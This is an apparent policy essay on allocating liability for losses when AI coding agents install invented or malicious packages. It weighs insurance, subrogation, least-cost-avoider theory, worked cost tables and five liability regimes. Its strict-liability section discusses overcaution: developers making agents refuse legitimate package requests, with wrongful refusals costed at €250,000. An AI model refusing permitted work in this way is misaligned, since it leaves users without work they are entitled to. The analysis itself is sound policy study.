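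The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers both vendors and customers. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC tests agents against its own standard and charges less to insure safer ones. A security executive quoted by IT Brew (2025) expects other insurers to want "runtime guardrails", rules that software enforces while the agent works. One such rule could block packages less than a week old.

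AIUC also led a study, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The study estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude them, Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC profits if businesses buy specialist cover instead, but the estimate is plausible because specialist policies are so new.

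Insurers worry most about one AI model causing losses at many companies at once. An insurer can absorb one photo firm's €390,000 claim, but it would owe €195 million if the same invented component name caused equal losses at 500 similar firms it covered. A Verisk executive told Claims Journal that some insurers are discussing exclusions for this kind of event.

### When the insurer sues

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. This is called subrogation. In *Travelers v. Ignition Studio* (2015), an insurer that had paid a bank's costs after a data breach sued the company that had designed the bank's website.

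The insurer gets only the rights its customer had. If the photo firm's cyber insurer pays €390,000, it can recover at most €6,000 from the tool vendor, which may not cover its legal fees. In many US states, it may also have to wait until the firm has recovered its own uninsured losses. Some contracts rule out this kind of recovery, called subrogation, altogether, and many policies let a customer agree to this only before a loss.

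A consumer's insurer is in a stronger position, because Article 5 of the Product Liability Directive allows it to bring the consumer's claim, and the vendor's cap doesn't bind the consumer. Suppose a home insurer has paid €50 each to 500 of the photo app's users. It could claim the full €25,000 from the vendor if it proved the agent was defective. The photo firm's own insurer has paid more than fifteen times as much, but it could still claim only €6,000 for the firm's own loss and would have to recover the rest through the premiums it charges other firms.

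## Which allocation would make model developers take the right care?

The best allocation is probably shared liability, with a rule that stops contracts from cutting the developer's share to almost nothing. In the worked example below, a developer that expects to pay only 1% of the losses has a reason to check each package's age and reputation. Making developers pay for all the losses could reduce them further, but developers would probably also refuse more legitimate requests and release fewer open models. These predictions come from economic theory, since nobody seems to have measured how AI companies respond to liability for bad packages.

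### The least-cost avoider

Someone who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, credits the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase with bringing this idea into the study of accident law in the early 1960s. Calabresi's 1970 book, which Posner discusses, gave accident law the goal of minimising the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Under that goal, a €100 loss that would cost €150 to prevent should be accepted. To meet that goal, the law should place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost.

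A court may not know what each precaution costs. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) suggested that the court only has to decide which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on that comparison. That party pays for the accidents and decides which precautions are worthwhile. In the photo-app case, the tool vendor is a strong candidate because it can test a package check on all its customers' installations and then change the default setting for everyone.

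However, the vendor doesn't know that one stolen key can erase all the firm's photos, and the firm doesn't know how often the model invents names. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a general problem in AI supply chains, where nobody has a complete picture of the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing a system into layers and making whoever controls a layer liable when it fails. The developer would be liable for the invented name, the vendor for the installation and the photo firm for its storage. This is a sensible starting point, but the photos disappeared only because all three layers failed, so a court would still have to divide the loss among the three parties.

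### When does a precaution pay?

A company has a financial reason to take a precaution when its share of the avoided loss is larger than the cost of the precaution. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, writes the total cost to society as x + p(x)L, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. A company that bears only a share s of the loss minimises x + s·p(x)L. It pays the full cost of care but gets only part of the benefit, so it usually spends too little on care.

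Suppose users install a million packages through a coding agent, and the agent's vendor also develops the model.

| Step | Figure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Invented names | 4% | 40,000 | Measured in answers from models without tools |
| Names that someone has registered | 1% | 400 | Measured, but by counting names, not installs |
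| Registered names with malware | 1 in 25 | 16 | Measured, but a minimum |
| Loss per infection | €50,000 | €800,000 | Assumed |

The next table compares three precautions, each used on its own. Their costs and effects are assumptions. The review costs €1 per install and stops 90% of infections, the automatic check stops 75%, and retraining halves the number of invented names. "Yes" means the party responsible for the precaution would take it to save money.

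| Precaution | Cost | Loss avoided | Developer bears 0% | Developer bears 20% | Developer bears 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users review every install | €1,000,000 | €720,000 | No | No | No |
| Agent checks age and reputation | €5,000 | €600,000 | No | Yes, it saves the developer €120,000 | Yes, it saves €360,000 |
| Developer retrains the model | €200,000 | €400,000 | No | No, it saves only €80,000 | Yes, it saves €240,000 |

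Users wouldn't review every install even if they bore the entire loss, because the review costs more than it saves. The check is worthwhile for a developer that bears more than about 0.8% of the loss, but retraining is worthwhile only if the developer bears more than 50%.

But these precautions overlap. Once the agent has the check, only €200,000 of losses remain, and retraining would cost €200,000 to avoid €100,000 of them. A developer with a 60% share would therefore add the check and skip the retraining, which is also best for society. Retraining costs the same however many people use the model, so it becomes worthwhile at a larger scale. With the check in place, it saves society more than it costs above two million installs, and it saves a developer with a 20% share more than it costs above ten million.

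#### How far to trust the example

The 1% is the least reliable of the measured figures, because Churilov counted distinct names, and models suggest some names far more often than others. The true loss would be higher if attackers chose the common names, which they have good reason to do. They don't seem to have done so yet, since of the 104 names that all five models invented, only one had a new owner after six months, and that package was empty.

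The "1 in 25" could also be much too low, because nobody inspected 22 of the 25 packages. If one of those 22 contained malware, the loss would double from €800,000 to €1.6 million, and the users' €1 review would be worthwhile. If all 22 did, the loss would be €18.4 million. The case for the automatic check depends much less on this estimate, since the check would be worth its cost to society even if the total loss were only €7,000.

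The example may also overstate the danger. At a million installs a day, it implies 5,840 infections a year, but there are almost no confirmed cases. Registries may remove the malware before many people install it, or coding agents may invent fewer names than models without tools.

### Care, usage and what customers can see

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver who pays only for accidents caused by carelessness will drive carefully but may drive too many miles, because even careful driving causes some accidents and pedestrians bear those losses. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident they cause, so they have a reason to skip unnecessary trips.

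For a coding agent, installing more packages without supervision is the equivalent of driving extra miles. In the example, €200,000 of losses remain even with the check, or 20 cents per install. Under negligence, a developer that has added the check pays none of this, so the agent's price leaves out these losses and people use it too much. Under strict liability, the developer would add the 20 cents to its price. Some users would then decide that an unattended agent isn't worth the money for a system with valuable data.

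Strict liability has a corresponding weakness on the user's side, because a firm that expects full compensation has less reason to limit how often it runs the agent near its storage keys. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the parties' care and the size of the loss can get both sides' levels of activity right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. A lawmaker therefore has to decide whose activity matters more.

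Liability would be unnecessary if customers could see how risky each product was, because they would pay more for the safer ones. In Shavell's example, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't judge any particular kitchen, so a cleaner restaurant can't charge more and has no reason to pay for better hygiene. Buyers of coding agents are in much the same position. They can read that models invent about 4% of package names, but they can't easily compare how often each finished product installs a package with an invented name. Publishing that rate for every agent would give developers a reason to lower it, whoever was liable.

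### Companies that can't or won't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Suppose a small tool vendor has €50,000 and a 10% chance of causing a €400,000 loss, and a €4,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce total expected losses by €20,000, but under strict liability it would reduce the vendor's own expected loss by only €2,500, so the vendor wouldn't take it. Under negligence, taking the precaution would free the vendor from liability, which is worth €5,000, so the vendor would take it. A negligence rule can therefore give a company with little money more reason to take care than strict liability does.

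A liability cap has the same effect on a rich company. If a vendor's contract limits each claim to €6,000, the vendor pays at most 12% of the loss from a €50,000 infection, which is still enough to justify the check in the example. But if only one customer in 20 claims, the vendor's average share falls to 0.6%, and the check costs the vendor more than it saves.

Insurance can restore the incentive to take care if the insurer can see what its customer does. Shavell gives a safety device as an example of something easy to verify, and a setting that blocks new packages is similar. But an insurer can't easily tell whether programmers read approval prompts.

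Higher liability may also change who sells the risky product. *Liability and organizational choice* examines the concern that companies hand dangerous work to firms that are nearly insolvent. A model developer could stop selling agents and leave that business to startups with no money to pay victims. The article also notes that this strategy has a limit, because such a firm takes too little care and its accidents may create new liability for the larger company. That limit applies only if victims can sue the developer as well as the startup.

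### Would prices cancel out the allocation?

The worked example takes the developer's share of the loss as fixed, but a developer can change its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that this can make the allocation irrelevant. Tsoy models one developer that sells access to its model to several competing companies. If the law moves €10 of expected losses from a customer to the developer, the developer raises its fee by €10. Both make the same profit and invest the same amount in safety as before.

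This is a serious objection to any plan that only divides existing liability differently. But in Tsoy's model, the developer bargains with each customer over both the fee and the customer's own safety spending, whereas the photo firm clicked "accept" on standard terms at €100 a month, and the vendor knows nothing about its storage. The model also assumes that companies can pay what they owe. Making the two companies pay for losses that consumers now bear, unlike moving liability between them, creates a new cost for them, which in Tsoy's model can change how much they invest.

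That new liability can raise or lower safety spending, because it increases the benefit of that spending but reduces the profits that make the product worth investing in. Tsoy finds that investment rises if safety work can prevent most of the losses, and may fall if it can't. Losses from invented package names seem preventable, so liability for them should increase safety spending. Model developers would find it much harder to prevent losses from a hijacked version of a trusted package, so liability for those could just raise prices.

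Tsoy also finds that the developer may invest too little even without any legal problem. Its safety work benefits every company that uses the model, but the developer can collect only part of that benefit in fees.

#### Putting the duty only on the user or vendor

Safety rules aimed only at the companies that use a model can make the finished product less safe, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). They model a developer that builds a general model and a company that adapts it and sells the finished product. In a simple case that follows from their formulas, each company adds one unit of safety without regulation, so the product has two. If the law then requires the company selling the product to reach 1.8 units, the developer can add nothing, because its customer must reach 1.8 anyway, and the product's safety falls from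 two units to 1.8.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, strong enough standards for both companies avoid this problem and can even leave both better off. The model concerns minimum standards, but a similar problem could arise if only the photo firm had to check packages. Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and competition. The effect therefore looks like a risk rather than a firm prediction.

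### What models of software liability predict

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies for handling security flaws in ordinary software: the vendor pays for customers' losses, the vendor pays customers' costs of installing fixes, or the government sets security standards. The results depend heavily on how common zero-day attacks are, meaning attacks that exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a fix.

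| | Zero-day attacks are common | Zero-day attacks are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Doesn't improve welfare | Can improve security and welfare |
| Vendor pays for installing fixes | Paying part of the cost works best, if fixes are cheap enough to install | Paying the full cost can work well |
| Government sets standards | Less effective than sharing the cost of cheap fixes | Can work better than either kind of liability |

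August's *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* explains why making a vendor pay for losses often disappoints in the long run, after the vendor has had time to invest in better software. The vendor can limit its liability by raising the price until fewer people use the software, so some customers who would have benefited go without it.

An invented package resembles a zero-day attack, because nobody has published a warning when the first victim installs it. An outdated package such as node-serialize is closer to the opposite case. August and Tunca's results therefore support standards for outdated packages and count somewhat against full liability for invented ones. But their model concerns flaws that customers can patch, and the remedy for an invented package is not to install it. The warning about higher prices probably applies here better than the ranking of policies.

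*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether that party might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Developers know far more than regulators about their own models, which favours liability. But small vendors may be unable to pay, and victims may never find out that an agent chose the package. Those problems favour a basic rule that applies before any harm occurs, such as a mandatory package check.

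### Five ways to allocate the loss

The table applies these ideas to five possible regimes. It uses the earlier example, in which the automatic check reduces the loss from €800,000 to €200,000.

| Regime | Would the developer add the check? | Who bears the remaining €200,000? | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | Only if customers demand it | Users | More warnings and disclaimers |
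| Strict liability for the developer or vendor | Yes | Developer or vendor | Refusals, higher prices, fewer open models |
| Registry liability | Only if registries insist | Registries, until they run out of money | Less effort by developers |
| Joint liability with recourse | Yes | Everyone at fault, in proportion | Contracts that block recourse |
| Negligence with a safe harbour | Yes, if the standard requires it | Victims | Developers stop at the minimum |

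#### The user alone

If users bear the whole loss, a developer's cheapest response is to add warnings and tell customers to check everything. The developer might still improve its product to protect its reputation. Anthropic's command classifier and the offline defaults in Codex show that companies take some precautions even when they face little liability.

The security expert Daniel Geer thinks people should bear the costs of the insecure code they use, according to The New Republic. This has some appeal when the users are software firms, which know what data they hold and can keep backups. Lawfare's *Bad Code* replies that ordinary users are so bad at security that their demand won't produce better software. The worked example gives another reason against Geer's view, which is that reviewing every install costs users more than it saves.

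*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same logic to agents. If several parties can reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. Current rules expose the person who approves the last step to liability, but often not the designer of the part that caused the error.

#### Strict liability for the developer or vendor

Strict liability would produce the most care from a company that can afford to pay. Such a company would add the check, and a large developer would probably retrain its model too. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Lior's argument for strict liability, in which an AI agent's owner is compared to an employer. Lior would put most of the burden on manufacturers, and on hackers after a security breach. In a slopsquatting case, the hacker is usually impossible to find, so the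 manufacturer would probably pay.

The main danger is that the developer becomes too cautious. An agent that refuses to name any unfamiliar package will rarely install malware, but it will also be less useful. Suppose it wrongly refuses 5% of a million installs, and each refusal takes five minutes of a programmer's time, at €60 an hour. The refusals cost €250,000, more than the €200,000 of losses that remained after the check. The developer doesn't pay for that time directly, although it may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Limiting strict liability to packages that the agent installs itself would reduce the problem, because the agent could still suggest an unfamiliar package and let the user decide.

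Liability rules are harder to design for open models. A developer that releases its weights for free earns nothing to cover future claims and can't add a check to copies on other people's computers. If it were liable for every copy, it would probably stop releasing weights, and researchers would lose models like those *PackMonitor* tested its blocking method on. Exempting free models avoids this and leaves liability with whoever builds them into a product. But Tsoy finds that companies using an open model generally end up with less total safety investment, since no developer does extra safety work for them.

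A broader objection to strict liability comes from a well-known article by Polinsky and Shavell, cited in Hylton (2013), which found the case for product liability weak for many products. They argued that market pressure and regulation already make many widely sold products safer, while lawsuits are expensive. Goldberg and Zipursky published a reply defending product liability. The market argument is weaker than usual for coding agents because customers can't easily see how often each agent installs a bad package.

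*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes another approach, in which courts take away the profits a company made unjustly at other people's expense. This would do little to make model developers take care, because a vendor earning €100 a month from a programmer makes almost nothing from one bad installation, however much damage it causes.

#### Registry liability

If registries had to pay, the developer would pay nothing and would have no direct reason to fix its AI model or add a check. It might even take less care, as the developer does in Laufer and colleagues' model when someone else has to meet the standard.

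Supporters can reply that a registry is the least-cost avoider for the 104 names that all five models invent, because it can quickly reserve them. That is a good argument for requiring registries to reserve these names, but a weak one for making them pay for every malicious package. Shavell's analysis implies that liability beyond what a non-profit registry could pay wouldn't make it more careful.

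#### Joint liability with recourse

Joint liability gives every solvent party a reason to take care. Schneier argues in *Information Security and Externalities* that neither the software vendor nor the network owner should bear 100% of the liability for an attack.

A developer facing joint liability would have to worry about careless vendors. It might require them to use a package check, carry insurance or report bad installations to it, all of which would be useful. It would also try to make vendors reimburse it for claims. If a contract could move the developer's whole share to the photo firm, the developer would be back in the 0% column of the example. The law would therefore need to make the developer bear a minimum share, whatever the contract says. A 5% minimum would be several times the share needed to justify the check.

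An experiment with mock jurors suggests why victims may need joint liability. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 people in the United States and gave each two short stories about harm involving AI. In one story, an AI system deleted business data. About 36% of participants put some blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

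Much of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the system. This happened in 73% of cases if the company should have absorbed all the AI's blame, or 27% if the other parties should have split it in proportion to their existing shares. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. On a €100,000 claim in a state that reduces awards for the victim's own fault, the increase in the victim's share would cut the award from €90,000 to €75,000.

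Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Joint liability would protect a victim when the blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. Real juries also deliberate and hear from lawyers, so the size of the effect in court could be quite different.

Developers can fairly object that joint liability falls on whoever has the most money. If a developer is 5% at fault and everyone else at fault is bankrupt, it pays the whole award. Some US states compromise by applying joint liability only to defendants above a certain share of the fault, such as 50%. But a developer could then avoid it whenever the blame was spread widely, as it often is with software. For certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 AI law instead divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative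 fault.

#### Negligence with a safe harbour

A negligence rule with a safe harbour gives a developer a strong reason to add the required check and much less reason to do anything more. If attackers learned to register packages and wait until they were old enough to pass the check, it would become useless, but the developer could still keep its protection. The government would have to update the required check regularly.

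*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using logs and risk assessments as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. That makes sense, but a developer that measures its model's error rate and does nothing would create evidence against itself, so it might measure less or delete its logs sooner. A safe harbour could prevent this by protecting only developers that keep records of every installation for a fixed period.

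*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses two ways to make negligence easier to prove. The first is *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine under which a court presumes carelessness when an accident ordinarily happens only through negligence, and the defendant must then show that it took care. A court might apply this to an agent that installed a package created the day before. The second, proposed by Diamantis, is to compare an AI's performance with that of both humans and other algorithms, which would reward a developer for doing better than its rivals.

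*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes keeping fault-based liability where a court can reconstruct how the person and the AI worked together. It describes strict liability as better for victims where that evidence is missing. For coding agents, this approach could also discourage developers from deleting transcripts, because they would lose the chance to show that they had been careful.

Negligence seems the best rule for small vendors, which might ignore strict liability for damages they could never pay. Joint liability seems better for the largest developers because they can afford the remaining losses and spread them over millions of users. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) found little sign that earlier writers agreed on whether software liability should rest on negligence or product liability.

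#### Could the agent itself be liable?

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need the option of holding AI agents accountable, in addition to or instead of the people behind them, because punishing an employer doesn't always change an employee's behaviour, and the same may be true of a company and its AI agent. Lior rejects giving AI its own legal status and would keep its maker responsible.

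Making coding agents themselves liable for the package names they invent would add little. Today's agents own nothing, so a victim could collect only if a company had set money aside. Unless the law also made the company liable, the agent would be another defendant that can't pay.

### Does liability change what companies do?

There is evidence from other fields that liability reduces accidents. Posner cites several studies that found that liability for negligence reduces car accidents, partly because careless drivers pay more for insurance. Schwartz, a law professor, reviewed the evidence on tort law in general and concluded that it deters carelessness moderately, but less precisely than in economists' models.

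Shifting liability to one party may also weaken the other's incentive to take care. Calabresi believed that making employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault had greatly reduced accidents. Posner replies that it isn't clear whether accidents fell, and that injuries may have increased because workers became less careful. A photo firm that could recover every loss from its vendor might likewise spend less on backups.

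This evidence may not apply well to software. A driver usually knows about a crash at once and can be identified, but a firm may take months to discover that its keys were stolen and never learn which program installed the malware. If investigators traced only one breach in ten to the agent, a developer assigned 60% of the liability would expect to pay 6% of the losses. That would still justify the automatic check in the example, but the much more expensive retraining would need far more users to be worthwhile.

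Researchers could test the theory using the EU's new product liability rules, which cover a hobbyist's losses but not a business's. They could have agents on personal and business plans install the same harmless test packages in the EU and the United States, before and after the rules take effect in each EU country. If liability makes vendors more careful, agents on personal plans in the EU should become more cautious than the others. Finding no difference wouldn't prove that liability had no effect, because a vendor might improve every plan at once for simplicity.
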